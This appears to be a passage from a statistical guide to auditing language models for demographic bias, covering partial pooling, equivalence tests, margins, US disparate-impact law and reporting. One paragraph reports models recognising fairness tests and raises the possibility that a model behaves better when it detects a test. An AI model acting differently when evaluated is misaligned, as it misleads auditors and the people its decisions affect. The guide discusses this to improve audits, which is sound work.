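The random-effects model also improves the estimates for individual scenarios. A measured gap of 4.6 points is more likely to be too high than too low if the other nine average about two. *Partial pooling* draws each measured gap towards the mean:

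partially pooled gap = pooled gap + B × (measured gap − pooled gap),

where B = τ²/(τ² + SE²). With much noise and little spread, B is near 0 and every scenario gets nearly the same estimate. With little noise and a wide spread, B is near 1 and the estimates hardly move. B is 0.09 for Model X and 0.80 for Model Y.

| Scenario | X, measured | X, partially pooled | Y, measured | Y, partially pooled |
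|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loan | 0.3 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Job offer | 4.6 | 2.4 | −5.4 | −4.3 |
| Scholarship | 0.2 | 2.0 | −4.8 | −3.8 |
| Credit limit | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Parole | 4.1 | 2.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

Pooling reduces the average of Model X's three significant gaps from 4.2 points to 2.4, which removes most of the exaggeration caused by selecting the largest gaps. Model Y's large gaps remain large after pooling because noise with a standard error of 1.5 points is very unlikely to have produced them.

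However, the figures for X are too uniform, because the formula treats the estimated spread of 0.5 as exact. A *hierarchical Bayesian model* avoids this by averaging over all the spreads compatible with the data. The analyst first gives the average gap and the spread *prior distributions*, which describe what values are plausible before seeing the data. With flat priors on both, X's estimated gap on job offers is about 2.9 points instead of 2.4, because the true spread could well be larger than 0.5.

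Bayesian models have other advantages for audits. They can work directly with counts of yes-or-no answers, so a scenario in which the AI approved everyone needs no clipping. They can include further levels, such as names within groups or several versions of the same AI. They also give probabilities that are easy to explain, such as a 90% probability that the AI disfavours the group on loans. However, with only a few scenarios, the result depends noticeably on the prior for the spread, so the auditor should report that prior and try another.

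Partial pooling is risky when one scenario truly differs from the rest. If a model is biased only on loans and the loan data are noisy, pooling will pull the estimated loan gap towards zero. A lender should also look at the unpooled estimate and collect more loan cases.

### Estimating the share of biased scenarios

Some readers will still want to know how many scenarios are biased. Suppose a share π of scenarios has a true gap and the rest have none. The expected share of significant results is

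π × power + (1 − π) × α,

where α is the false positive rate, usually 0.05. Solving for π gives

π = (observed share − α)/(power − α).

Three of Model X's ten scenarios show a significant gap, and the power to detect a gap of 2.2 points is 0.31. The estimated share of scenarios with a real gap is therefore π = 0.25/0.26 = 0.96, or nearly all of them.

That estimate depends on the assumptions that every biased scenario has the same gap of 2.2 points, that the others have a gap of exactly zero, and that the tests are independent and have the stated false positive rate. It is also very noisy. If one scenario had been significant instead of three, the estimate would have been 19%, and if five had been, it would have been an impossible 173%. For Model Y, the pooled gap is zero, so the power calculated from it equals α and the formula divides by zero.

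The choice of a 2.2-point gap for the power calculation matters most. X's average gap and number of significant gaps would also fit a model with a gap of 8.4 points in about 26% of scenarios and no gap in the rest. Only the individual gaps make that explanation implausible, because none is above 4.6 points.

Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021) develop this approach in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* for psychology and brain imaging, where researchers test each participant for an effect and want to know how common it is in the population. They argue that power usually can't be specified, because it depends on the size of each participant's effect, so they set it to 1. For Model X this gives (0.30 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.26, and their Bayesian method gives a 95% interval from about 6% to 59%.

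The 26% estimates the share of scenarios in which this audit, with this number of fillings, would detect a real gap, so it is a cautious lower estimate of the share of biased scenarios. Like the significance count, it rises with the size of the audit. With four times as many fillings, the expected figure for Model X would be about 82%.

Ince and colleagues make a good case for reporting prevalence alongside the average. In one of their simulations, the participants' true effects averaged zero but varied widely, as Model Y's gaps do. A test of the average correctly found no difference from zero, although 32 of 50 participants had individually significant effects, which gave an estimated prevalence of 62%. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* notes that the method also applies to other units, including neural networks, so an auditor could use it to estimate how many models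 in a collection have a detectable bias.

Ince and colleagues also suggest estimating the prevalence of effects above various sizes, which avoids artificially dividing scenarios into those with a bias and those without. The random-effects model allows a similar calculation. If Model Y's true gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.0, about half of all such scenarios have a gap of more than two points in either direction.

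### Discrimination across 108 employers

Labour economics provides the fullest example of estimating a distribution of gaps. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 84,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. They sampled up to 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county, and aimed to send each job four pairs of applications. Each pair had one application with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. A company corresponds to a scenario in an AI audit, and its jobs correspond to the scenario's fillings.

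Applicants with Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear from the employer within 30 days. Kline and colleagues estimated that, after removing sampling error, this gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points between companies. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, about 13% of companies would favour Black applicants, but the data are also compatible with no company doing so.

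The researchers therefore estimated the shape of the distribution instead of assuming it. They used *deconvolution*, which finds a distribution of true gaps that would produce the measured ones once noise is added. Most companies had a small gap and a few had a very large one. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) used earlier experiments to reach a similar conclusion about individual jobs, finding that most employers barely discriminate but a few do so heavily.

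Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but the gender gap varied more between companies than the racial gap did, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, much as Model Y favours the group on loans and disfavours it on jobs. Because these differences cancelled out, a study that reported only the average would have found no gender discrimination.

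Counting the companies with significant gaps would have been just as misleading. Kline and colleagues limited the false discovery rate to 5% and identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, but only one that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women. They explain that more companies discriminate by race than by gender, so the same measured gap is stronger evidence of racial discrimination. The 23 companies accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts lost to racial discrimination, and the rest were lost at companies the test could not identify.

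In *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), the same researchers graded 97 of the companies. They gave two companies different grades only when they were sufficiently confident which one discriminated more. For a single pair, this meant a probability of at least 80%. The method produced three grades, and white applicants had a 24% advantage in contact rates at the companies with the worst grade and a 3% advantage at those with the best. Adding each company's industry, which explained about half of the variation, allowed four grades.

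Under the same rule, an auditor could not rank Model X's ten scenarios and would give them all the same grade. The measured gap is 4.6 points on job offers and 0.2 points on scholarships, but after partial pooling, the probability that the true gap is larger on job offers is about 73%.

When gaps vary, the next step is to find out why. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), another résumé experiment, found an overall gap of 2.1 points against Black men compared with White men. In management jobs, four of the five other groups faced gaps of 3.3 to 5.1 points compared with White men. The study tested directly whether the gaps differed between occupations and rejected equality at the 1% level, which is stronger evidence than comparing which gaps were significant. An auditor could compare financial, medical and legal scenarios in the same way, preferably using categories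 chosen before seeing the results.

### Pooling models as well as scenarios

Pooling can also reveal a difference too small to detect in any single model. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) asked 20 language models to choose between two people in 24 scenarios. Being chosen was good for the person in 12 scenarios, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and bad in the other 12, such as a layoff or an eviction. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the gender or ethnicity labels swapped the second time.

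In the favourable scenarios, most individual models showed no significant difference between ethnic groups. But when Rozado pooled the decisions of all 20 models, White candidates were chosen slightly less often (p < 10⁻¹⁸). Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was only 0.035. Squaring it shows that ethnicity explained about 0.1% of the variation in who was chosen. The difference disappeared when Rozado removed the line stating each candidate's ethnicity and left only the names.

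These results are compatible. If the models behave alike, a gap estimated from one of them has a standard error about 4.5 times as large as one estimated from all 20, so single-model tests would usually miss a difference this small. But the pooled p-value is probably too low, because the test treated every decision as independent even though all 20 models judged the same documents in the same 12 scenarios. Users of one model also can't learn from a 20-model average how that model behaves. A random-effects analysis of the gap in each model and scenario would have estimated both the average gap and how much it varies across models and scenarios.

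The measured gender bias depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. In the favourable scenarios, the models chose women 56.4% of the time, an advantage of 12.8 points over men. In the unfavourable ones, they chose men 51.3% of the time, which gave women an advantage of only 2.6 points. The average of the two advantages is 7.7 points, which is 5.1 points away from each.

### What the average is over

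A random-effects model treats the scenarios as a random sample from a larger population. Auditors rarely have such a sample, since nobody has a list of all the decisions that people might give to a language model. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to write their scenarios may have biased the range of applications. Their set has three scenarios about approving a loan and one about an organ transplant. With equal weights, minting an NFT (a digital collectible) counts as much as granting parole, and the pooled gap is an average over that particular list.

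One solution is to limit the claim to the ten scenarios tested. Differences between scenarios then no longer add uncertainty, so the standard error of the average is 1.5/√10, or 0.47 points, for both X and Y. Y's interval narrows from ±2.4 to ±0.9. This result is legitimate, but it doesn't apply to other scenarios, and the auditor has to state which interval the report gives.

A company that knows how it will use the model can get a more relevant estimate by weighting each scenario by the number of decisions it expects to make. Suppose 80% of a lender's decisions with Model Y will be about loans and 20% about credit limits. Its weighted gap is 0.8 × 6.0 + 0.2 × 2.1 = 5.2 points, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.6. An employer that uses the same model only for job offers has a gap of −5.4 points, so the pooled gap of zero would mislead both the lender and the employer.

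Even a well-chosen list of scenarios may leave out details that change the gap. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral on hiring decisions, always with an instruction not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the racial and gender gaps were close to zero. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points when the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For Mistral Small, the gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 points to 11.

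The size of the gap depended on combinations of details that would have been hard to predict. When the prompt described Meta's culture, three leading models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they wrote out their reasoning first, then returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10%. The direction was more stable than the size. Whenever a gap appeared, the models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

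An audit that used only simple prompts would have found small gaps that varied little between scenarios. Its prediction interval would have been narrow and would probably have excluded the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found with realistic prompts. Adding more simple scenarios would have narrowed the interval further. To measure how much the gaps vary with the instructions and background details, an auditor has to vary these within each scenario and include them in the statistical model as another random effect. An auditor of a particular application should start from the prompts it actually uses.

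## When a gap is large enough to matter, and when its absence is shown

All ten of Model Z's gaps are statistically significant, but none is larger than a quarter of a percentage point. The auditor has to decide whether a gap that small matters, because no test can settle it. Once the auditor has chosen a *margin*, the smallest gap that would matter, an interval shows whether the true gap is probably larger or smaller than that.

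Suppose the auditor of the three invented models sets a margin of 1 point in either direction before seeing the data. Each interval then leads to one of three verdicts:

- *Beyond the margin*, if the whole 95% interval lies above 1 or below −1.
- *Within the margin*, if the whole 90% interval lies between −1 and 1.
- *Undecided*, in every other case.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
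| Pooled gap | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.20 |
| 95% interval | 1.1 to 3.3 | −2.4 to 2.4 | 0.17 to 0.23 |
| 90% interval | 1.3 to 3.1 | −1.9 to 1.9 | 0.17 to 0.23 |
| Verdict on the pooled gap | Beyond | Undecided | Within |
| Scenarios beyond the margin | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Scenarios undecided | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Scenarios within the margin | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Model Z has the highest significance count, but it is the only one of the three that the auditor has shown to be nearly neutral. Model X's average is slightly beyond the margin. Model Y's average is inconclusive, but its gaps on loans, job offers and scholarships are all beyond the margin.

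The auditor has to fix the margin in advance, because choosing it later would make any verdict possible. For example, Model X's average gap exceeds any margin below about 1.1 points and falls within any margin above 3.1, but the verdict is undecided for margins in between.

An undecided gap has not been shown to be small. With a standard error of 1.5 points, the 90% interval for one scenario is 4.9 points wide, too wide to fit within the 2-point margin from −1 to 1. None of X's or Y's scenarios could therefore have been shown to fall within the margin, even with a measured gap of exactly zero.

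### Two one-sided tests

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no gap until the data contradict it, so a small or noisy audit works in the model's favour. An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the gap is at least as large as the margin, and the model passes only if the data contradict that. The usual procedure is called *two one-sided tests*, or TOST:

1. For the lower test, assume that the true gap is −margin or lower. Calculate (gap + margin)/SE, and reject the assumption if the result is above 1.645.
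2. For the upper test, assume that the true gap is +margin or higher. Calculate (gap − margin)/SE, and reject the assumption if the result is below −1.645.
3. Conclude that the gap is within the margin only if both tests reject. The p-value is the larger of the two.

For Model Z, the results are (0.20 + 1)/0.0158 = 76 and (0.20 − 1)/0.0158 = −51, so it passes easily. For Model Y, they are 0.95 and −0.95. Its threshold is 1.83 instead of 1.645 because its standard error comes from only ten scenarios. Y fails both tests, with a p-value of 0.18.

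Each one-sided test allows a 5% chance of error, so the matching interval is the 90% interval, not the 95% one. The auditor doesn't need to correct for running two tests because the model has to pass both. A model whose true gap is as large as the margin will pass at most 5% of the time.

Showing that a gap is small takes a lot of data. If the true gap is zero, an 80% chance of showing that it is within the margin requires a standard error of about a third of the margin. For a margin of 1 point, that is a standard error of 0.34 points, which takes about 19 times as many fillings per scenario as the audit of X and Y had. If the true gap is half a point, it takes about 56 times as many.

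A model can also pass the equivalence test on its average gap while treating groups very differently in individual scenarios. If the auditor limits the claim about Model Y to the ten scenarios tested, the 90% interval runs from −0.8 to 0.8, and Y passes. This is correct, since the gaps average close to zero, but Y still favours the group by 6 points on loans. An auditor can claim that a model treats a group nearly equally in every scenario only if the model passes the equivalence test in each one.

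### 81 significant results, 43 beyond the margin

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, show how much a margin can change a count. They asked eight decision models, of the kind Havinga audited, which of two answers to a question was better. They then changed something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, and counted how many verdicts changed. From this they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when the same prompt was repeated, because some models change their verdicts even then.

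A result counted as a bias only if its whole 95% interval was above 5 changed verdicts in 100. In 11 of the study's 12 tests, the verdict should stay the same, which gives 88 model-test pairs. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 81 of the 88 were statistically significant, but only 43 were beyond the 5-in-100 margin. Most of the models repeat nearly all their verdicts, so even a handful of changes is statistically significant.

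Lukassen and colleagues describe their margin as a judgment call and also report results for two others. Sixty-five pairs fall beyond a margin of 2 in 100, and 30 fall beyond a margin of 10 in 100. All eight models are biased by emotional tone whichever margin is used. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

The "undecided" verdict also helps when comparing models. Solar Decide had the fewest biases of the eight, with three in the 12 tests, but another seven tests were undecided. Its intervals are wide because it changes about one in ten of its decisions when some prompts are repeated. A count of biases alone would have made it look like the most robust model.

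Most of these tests cover non-demographic cues, such as fake citations, padding and claims about what most people prefer. Only one mentions demographic groups, by adding a note such as "Assistant A identifies as Black". The note's effect was significant in seven of the eight models but exceeded the margin only in Kev, where it changed 9 verdicts in 100.

Even that result may have little to do with identity. A control note that described the assistant as a software engineer changed 5 in 100 of Kev's verdicts, and across all eight models the identity notes changed no more verdicts than the control did. An auditor should compare a demographic edit with a neutral edit of the same kind before applying the margin. A note about an AI assistant's identity is very different from a job applicant's name, so the test is weak evidence of how these models would treat people.

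### 40,726 requests and no surviving difference

Vohra and Ravikiran sent five models 40,726 requests. They planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants) and three formats (ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings) across hiring, lending and triage. None of the comparisons was significant after correction, so they had to show that this null result was informative.

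They took their margins from the charitable aid study they were trying to replicate. That study had found differences of up to 0.090 points in ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, and 0.067 positions in rankings.

In the hiring ratings, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants. The 95% interval, from 0.002 to 0.092, just excludes zero, so the difference would have been significant without the correction. But the 90% interval ends at 0.084, so the gap is within the margin. This shows that the gap is smaller than one found in an earlier study, but it could still be harmful.

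The original hiring sample was too small to show equivalence in the rankings, with an equivalence p-value of 0.325. Vohra and Ravikiran then collected 600 more sets of four applications, for a total of 750. The estimated difference between Black and White applicants fell to 0.008 positions, with an equivalence p-value of 0.013 and a 90% interval that rules out differences larger than 0.052 positions. They disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first estimate. This is a weaker design than fixing the sample size in advance, but the equivalence margin came from someone else's results.

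The audit rules out a ranking penalty of the published size in hiring, but it neither finds nor rules out one in lending or triage. The standard errors are 0.047 positions in lending and 0.083 in triage, so a 90% interval in either field would be wider than the range from −0.067 to 0.067. Even an estimate of zero would not have ruled out a penalty of that size.

The results for yes-or-no hiring decisions can be compared with the invented models. The gap was −0.2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.17, which would be within a margin of 1 point.

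Being listed first gave an advantage of 0.11 positions, more than the margin for race. But the interval for this advantage, from 0.03 to 0.18, includes the margin, so it is undecided whether even this effect is large enough to matter.

### Planting a known gap

Another way to check a null result is to add a gap of known size to the data and see whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings, adding gaps measured in standard deviations.

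| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but only the two largest are distinguishable from zero. The margin of 0.067 positions is about 0.06 standard deviations, so the analysis is reliable for gaps at least four times as large as the one in dispute. An auditor should plant gaps close to the margin, because recovering a huge gap is little evidence that the analysis can detect a small one.

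Morla and colleagues also recovered a large planted bias, and they calculated how often their audit would detect smaller ones. With twelve profiles and three runs of each, as in their lending and triage tests, it would detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations of the noise 92% of the time, but one of 0.5 only 48% of the time. The differences they found in hiring were between 0.16 and 0.31, so their null results in lending and triage can't rule out gaps of that size.

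Planting a gap in the answers tests the statistics but not the prompts. If a model doesn't associate a name with a group, the audit will find nothing, however good the analysis is. Morla and colleagues therefore asked four models and ten people which race each name suggested, and every answer matched the intended race. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure this, but they reran the original charitable-aid materials on their five models. Both estimates had the same direction as the published effects, but neither could be distinguished from zero.

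A model might also behave better because it recognises a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and asked about the purpose, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They did so 2% of the time for mixed-quality sets, in which the applications also differed in quality, and never for single applications. The ratings and rankings in the equivalence tests came from these two less obvious formats. However, when the question was multiple choice and included "a test of fairness" as an option, models picked it for 70% of the mixed-quality sets and for 74% of similar sets with no demographic contrast. An auditor who asks models whether they recognise a test should therefore let them answer in their own words.

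### Where a margin can come from

Experiments on human employers offer one benchmark. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of 3.2 percentage points between Black- and White-sounding names, and Kline and colleagues found 2.1 points across large companies. A margin well below these would at least require a model to discriminate less than the people it replaces. But the benchmark depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or log-odds. Employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment called back fewer than one applicant in ten, and the same difference in log-odds at a base rate of 50% would be about 11 points. For a model that approves half of all applicants, a 3.2-point margin is therefore much stricter than one based on the log-odds. Human discrimination is also a poor measure of what is acceptable, since much of it is illegal.

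The number of people affected is a better starting point for a company that knows how it will use the model. Suppose a lender decides on 50,000 applications a year from the group and wants its model to change the outcome for no more than 100 of them. The margin is then 100/50,000, or 0.2 points. Even Model Z is undecided at that margin, and it would be beyond a margin of 0.1 points. The same model can therefore be acceptable for a small lender and not for a large one. Some auditors will find this strange, because each rejected applicant loses the same amount either way. The margin should also depend on the stakes, and be smaller for parole than for refunds.

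A third possible source is the law, which has used numerical thresholds for decades.

### The four-fifths rule and two standard deviations

US employment law distinguishes *disparate treatment* from *disparate impact*. Disparate treatment is treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact is using a practice that excludes one group more than another and is not necessary for the job, even if no one intended to discriminate. Regulators and courts have used two numerical screens to identify disparate impact.

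The *four-fifths rule*, which flags selection-rate ratios below 0.80, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares each group with the most selected one. The other screen, the *two-standard-deviation convention*, goes back to two Supreme Court cases of 1977, *Castaneda v. Partida* and *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. For two selection rates, it amounts to calculating

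z = (p₁ − p₀) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) ),

where p is the selection rate for both groups together, and treating a result beyond about 2 or 3 as suspicious. With a threshold of 2, this is almost the same as a significance test at the 5% level.

The two screens fail in different ways.

| Applicants per group | Selection rates | Ratio | Standard deviations | Below four-fifths? | Beyond two standard deviations? |
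|---:|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| 10 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 60% and 20% | 0.33 | 1.8 | Yes | No |
| 100,000 | 50% and 41% | 0.82 | 40 | No | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 50.0% and 49.8% | 0.996 | 2.8 | No | Yes |

In small samples, the four-fifths rule often flags chance differences as bias. If an employer selects from ten applicants per group and every applicant has a 50% chance, the ratio will fall below 0.80 for one group or the other 56% of the time. The two-standard-deviation convention can miss real bias in samples this small, since selection rates of 60% and 20% would differ by less than two standard deviations.

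In very large samples, a gap can pass the four-fifths rule even when it is both certain and serious. With 100,000 applicants per group, selection rates of 50% and 41% pass, though one group gets 9,000 fewer jobs. The two-standard-deviation convention, by contrast, flags a gap of 0.2 percentage points once there are a million applicants per group. The Guidelines address some of these problems by allowing smaller differences to count if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones not to count if they are based on small numbers.

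Neither screen gives a good margin for auditing a model. At a base rate of 50%, a group's approval rate has to be more than 10 points lower to fail the four-fifths rule, so Models X, Y and Z would all pass in every scenario. The rule allows a gap of 19 points at a base rate of 95%, but only 1.4 points at 7%. The gap allowed by the two-standard-deviation convention shrinks as the sample grows, so the convention doesn't set a margin.

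Both screens were also designed for real applicants, who differ in qualifications, not for matched applications. Morla and colleagues, whose hiring audit included one ratio of 0.77, stress that their benchmark can't replace an audit of a company's own applicants. The two kinds of audit can give different results. For example, a model that penalises a group's names may pass the four-fifths rule if that group's applicants are better qualified.

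### The legal status of the thresholds in late 2026

The federal government now rejects the Guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises federal agencies on the law, concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. According to the Justice Department, the Guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of likely intent.

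The opinion did not change Title VII. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that individuals can still sue for disparate impact under the statute, and that state-law claims are unaffected. The two-standard-deviation convention comes from court decisions, so withdrawing the Guidelines would not abolish it.

OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the Guidelines from its own hiring rules effective 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind them altogether, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Employers still have to keep the records that the Guidelines require. The government renewed that requirement until June 2029 two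 weeks after the legal opinion, according to DirectEmployers (2026).

Supporters of disparate-impact law argue that AI makes the law more necessary. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI screening can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. Intent would then be very difficult to prove.

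New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools, with public selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. It sets no minimum ratio, so a company can publish a ratio of 0.60 and still comply with the audit requirement. Because this is a city law, rescinding the federal Guidelines would not repeal it.

The dispute over disparate impact matters less for matched audits than it might seem. The Justice Department worries that employers will favour some applicants by race to equalise the numbers. In a matched audit, the applications differ only in the applicant's group, so a gap in either direction is evidence of different treatment, and the way to close it is to make the model ignore the group.

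### Does a margin permit discrimination?

With a margin of 1 point, a model can pass even if people's group changes the outcome for dozens in every 10,000. An employer that rejects even one applicant because of race may be breaking the law, whatever its average gap. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates had passed a promotion exam at 68% of the white rate, but the state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white ones. The Supreme Court held that the favourable overall result was no defence, because Title VII protects individuals. By the same reasoning, a lender can't defend bias in its loan decisions by pointing to an average gap of zero across ten kinds of decision.

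This is a good reason not to treat a margin as a permitted amount of discrimination, but auditors still need one, because no finite audit can show that a gap is exactly zero. An auditor who refuses to set a margin will usually rely on a finding of "no significant difference", which can be far more lenient. With a true gap of 2.2 points and a standard error of 1.5, a significance test would miss the gap in a given scenario 69% of the time. The model could never pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1 point on the same data.

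Even when a model passes, its developer should remove a known bias if that is easy to do. Model Z's gap is within the margin, but the audit still showed that the model responds to the person's group. Deleting names from the applications might remove that response.

The objection is most persuasive when the gap is an average of opposite effects. An equivalence test on the gap cannot detect flips that cancel out, so the auditor must also examine the flips. A single flip is weak evidence of bias, because harmless rewording also flips decisions. But if a decision changes every time the auditor changes the applicant's race, and never when the auditor makes a neutral edit, the model is treating that applicant differently because of race, even if the average gap is small.

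## How to report the results: a worked example

Reporting only that Model X is significantly biased in three of ten scenarios omits the size and direction of the bias and the results for the other seven. The table below includes this information for all three invented models. Gaps are in percentage points, the base rate is 50% and the margin is 1 point in either direction.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
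|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pooled gap (95% interval) | 2.2 (1.1 to 3.3) | 0.0 (−2.4 to 2.4) | 0.20 (0.17 to 0.23) |
| Between-scenario spread | 0.5 | 3.0 | about 0 |
| Scenarios with a positive gap, of 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Significant scenarios | 3 positive | 1 positive, 2 negative | 10 positive |
| Significant after Bonferroni correction | 1 positive | 1 positive, 2 negative | 10 positive |
| Interval wholly beyond 1 point | 2 positive | 1 positive, 2 negative | 0 |
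| Gap that one scenario's test has an 80% chance of detecting | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.14 |

The pooled gap comes first because it gives the size and direction of the average bias. The spread shows whether that average describes the individual scenarios, which it does for Model X but not for Model Y. The number of positive gaps is a check on the pooled gap, and for Model X it shows that the average doesn't come from one or two extreme scenarios.

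The last row helps explain the significance counts. Model Z's average gap is larger than the smallest gap a single scenario's test could reliably detect, but Model X's is only about half that size.

### What to write about each model

Most readers will see only a sentence or two summarizing the table. The next table compares a summary an auditor might write from the significance count alone with the one the auditor should publish.

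| | From the count alone | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | Model X is biased in three of ten scenarios. | Model X favoured the group in all ten scenarios, by 2.2 percentage points on average (95% interval 1.1 to 3.3). This is more than the 1-point margin set before the audit. The audit found no clear difference between scenarios. |
| Model Y | Model Y is biased in three of ten scenarios. | Model Y favoured the group on loans by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 3.1 to 8.9), but disfavoured it on job offers by 5.4 (2.5 to 8.3) and on scholarships by 4.8 (1.9 to 7.7). These gaps cancel out in the ten-scenario average of 0.0 (−2.4 to 2.4). In the other seven scenarios, the audit was too small to show whether the gap exceeds 1 point. |
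| Model Z | Model Z is biased in all ten scenarios. | Model Z favoured the group in all ten scenarios, but by only 0.20 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.17 to 0.23), or about 20 people in 10,000. Every gap is within the 1-point margin. |

The count produces the same sentence for X and Y and the most alarming one for Z. The recommended text for Y singles out the three largest gaps, which noise has probably exaggerated, so the full report should also give their partially pooled estimates of 4.8, −4.3 and −3.8 points.

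None of the recommended sentences calls a model fair. Vohra and Ravikiran are similarly careful. Black applicants received slightly higher hiring ratings in four of their five models, but the difference was significant only before correction, and they describe it as "below the correction threshold rather than as zero". They also warn against reading their null results as certifying that a model is fair.

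Ranking the models requires a separate test. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about which of two models is better held up only when the analysis both paired results by question and corrected for multiple comparisons. *Evalci*'s case study of a public ranking of nine models found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction for the 36 possible pairs.

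To compare the invented models, the auditor can subtract one model's gap from another's in each scenario, then test the ten differences. X's average gap is 2.0 points larger than Z's (interval 0.9 to 3.1, p = 0.003), and this difference is still significant after a Bonferroni correction for three pairs of models. X's average gap is also 2.2 points larger than Y's, but the interval (−0.8 to 5.2) includes zero. So although X's average gap is significant and Y's is not, the auditor can't conclude that X favours the group more than Y does on average.

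### How to state a count

A significance count can still be useful if the auditor gives these details with it:

- The denominator, and whether it counts statistical tests or individual decisions.
- The number of significant gaps in each direction.
- The test, the significance level and the unit of analysis.
- The correction for multiple tests, and the family of tests it covers.
- The number of significant results to expect from an unbiased model.
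- The smallest gap that the test could reliably detect.

For Model X, the report could read: "Three of ten scenarios had a significant gap, all in the group's favour (two-sided z test at the 5% level, with fillings as the unit of analysis). One remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. An unbiased model would average 0.5 significant scenarios before correction. Each uncorrected test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 4.2 points."

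Vohra and Ravikiran provide most of these details for their count of zero out of 36. They name the family of tests and the correction (Benjamini-Hochberg), and state that their least sensitive test could detect an effect of 0.22 standard deviations. They later ran five more analyses, but reported them separately so that they could not change the original count.

It helps to give the count both before and after correction, as Blandfort and colleagues do. They tested whether short cues, such as a user's stated preference, push a model more easily towards one group than another in conditions where it had shown no clear preference without a cue. On questions about whom to save, 44.4% of these conditions had a significant asymmetry before correction and 43.0% after. On BBQ, the share fell from 39.3% to 28.6%. A reader who saw only the uncorrected figures would have thought the two results about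 equally solid.

The same study shows why a count of significant effects should record their direction. In 17.7% of the significant effects on the questions about whom to save, the model moved away from the group that the cue favoured. A count that ignored direction would have included these as successful attempts to influence the model.

The unit of analysis matters most in very large audits. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has about 2 billion data points, enough to make almost any difference statistically significant. It therefore averages each entity's scores over the templates and tests those averages, so the sample size is the number of entities.

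Some counts should be reported without a p-value. Havinga asked six models how acceptable it would be to insult or harm a man or a woman to prevent a disaster. The average rating was higher for the man in all 120 combinations of model, act and disaster. A sign test would give a misleadingly small p-value, because it treats the combinations as independent even though they share models and acts. Havinga instead calls such counts descriptive.

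### The plot of every scenario

A *forest plot*, a chart used in meta-analysis, can show the size, direction and uncertainty of every gap at once. Each scenario gets one row, with a dot for the measured gap and a horizontal line for its 95% interval. The auditor sorts the rows from the largest positive gap to the largest negative one, draws a vertical line at zero and shades the range within the margin. The pooled gap and its prediction interval go in a separate row at the bottom.

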